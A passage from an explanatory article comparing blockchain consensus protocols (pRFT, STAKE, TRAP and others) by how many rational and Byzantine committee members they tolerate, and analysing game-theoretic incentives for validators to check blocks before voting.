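Srivastava and Gujar's own protocol, pRFT, does not rely on betrayers. After voting, all members publish the signatures they have received, and honest members look for anyone who signed twice. The protocol also requires more votes, 76 instead of 67 in a committee of 100. With this threshold, 49 attackers cannot create a fork even if all of them are malicious. If the 51 honest members are split as evenly as possible, the larger group has 26, which gives the attackers 75 votes in total. But 25 silent members can stop the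 ledger, so the protocol needs rational parties to dislike a standstill, which Srivastava and Gujar assume they do.

The table shows how many rational attackers each design tolerates in a committee of 100 with 20 malicious members. Naderi and Gramoli cite Solidus, a 2016 design, as an earlier robust ledger.

| Protocol | Condition | Rational attackers tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Solidus | k + t < n/3 | 13 |
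| TRAP, one decision | n > 3k/2 + 3t and n > 2(k + t) | 26 |
| pRFT | t < n/4 and k + t < n/2 | 29 |
| STAKE | t < n/3 and k + t < 2n/3 | 46 |

STAKE's figure is the highest, but it also depends on the most assumptions about money and the network. Naderi and Gramoli report that *CoBRA* (2025), which presents another proof-of-stake protocol, proves that no ledger can be (k,t)-robust in the general model. CoBRA avoids this result by assuming a known limit on message delays, while STAKE does so by tying stakes to liquid funds.

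### Validators who don't check

Rational committee members can also harm a ledger without attacking it. Members are supposed to check that a block is valid before voting, but checking takes effort, so a rational member may skip it. *Rational vs Byzantine Players in Consensus-based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2020) analyses a committee that has only rational and Byzantine members. The Byzantine members propose invalid blocks and vote only for those.

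Suppose there are ten members, two of them Byzantine, and a block needs six votes. Checking costs 3 and voting costs 1. Members who voted for an accepted block earn 10 each, and every rational member loses 50 if the committee accepts an invalid block. This game has at least three equilibria:

- Nobody rational votes. A single vote for a valid block would achieve nothing and cost 1, so the ledger stops and everyone gets zero.
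- All eight rational members vote without checking. The committee accepts an invalid block whenever the proposer is Byzantine, one time in five, so a rational member loses 1 on average. But a member who checked would pay 3 more and change nothing, and one who didn't vote would lose 10.
- The rational members among the first seven check, and those among the last three vote blindly. An invalid block gets at most five votes. Members who check earn 5.4 on average, and those who don't earn almost 9.

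In the third equilibrium, members check because one more blind vote could be the sixth. Under Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues' condition, this risk is enough to motivate them if an invalid block costs each rational member more than 34. In a committee ten times as large with the same proportions, a single vote would hardly ever be decisive, so the cost would have to exceed about 1.2 million.

The division of labour also depends on knowing the number of Byzantine members. If there were three instead of two, all among the first seven, an invalid block would get their three votes and three blind ones, enough for the block to be accepted.

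Reynouard and colleagues reach a similarly pessimistic result for committees that also include altruistic members. In standard voting protocols, honest checking is almost never a BAR Nash equilibrium, and when it is, small changes in the numbers of Byzantine and rational members can break it. They propose fining members who vote for invalid blocks and inserting deliberately invalid blocks as traps. If one block in 20 is a trap and checking costs 3, a fine of more than 60 makes checking worthwhile, even if nobody else ever proposes an invalid block. With both measures, honest checking remains an equilibrium for all numbers of Byzantine and rational members up to a certain limit.

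Rational members could instead try to discipline each other, for example by temporarily blocking the chain whenever someone votes without checking. Reynouard and colleagues reject this because Byzantine members could imitate lazy ones and provoke the others into blocking the chain.
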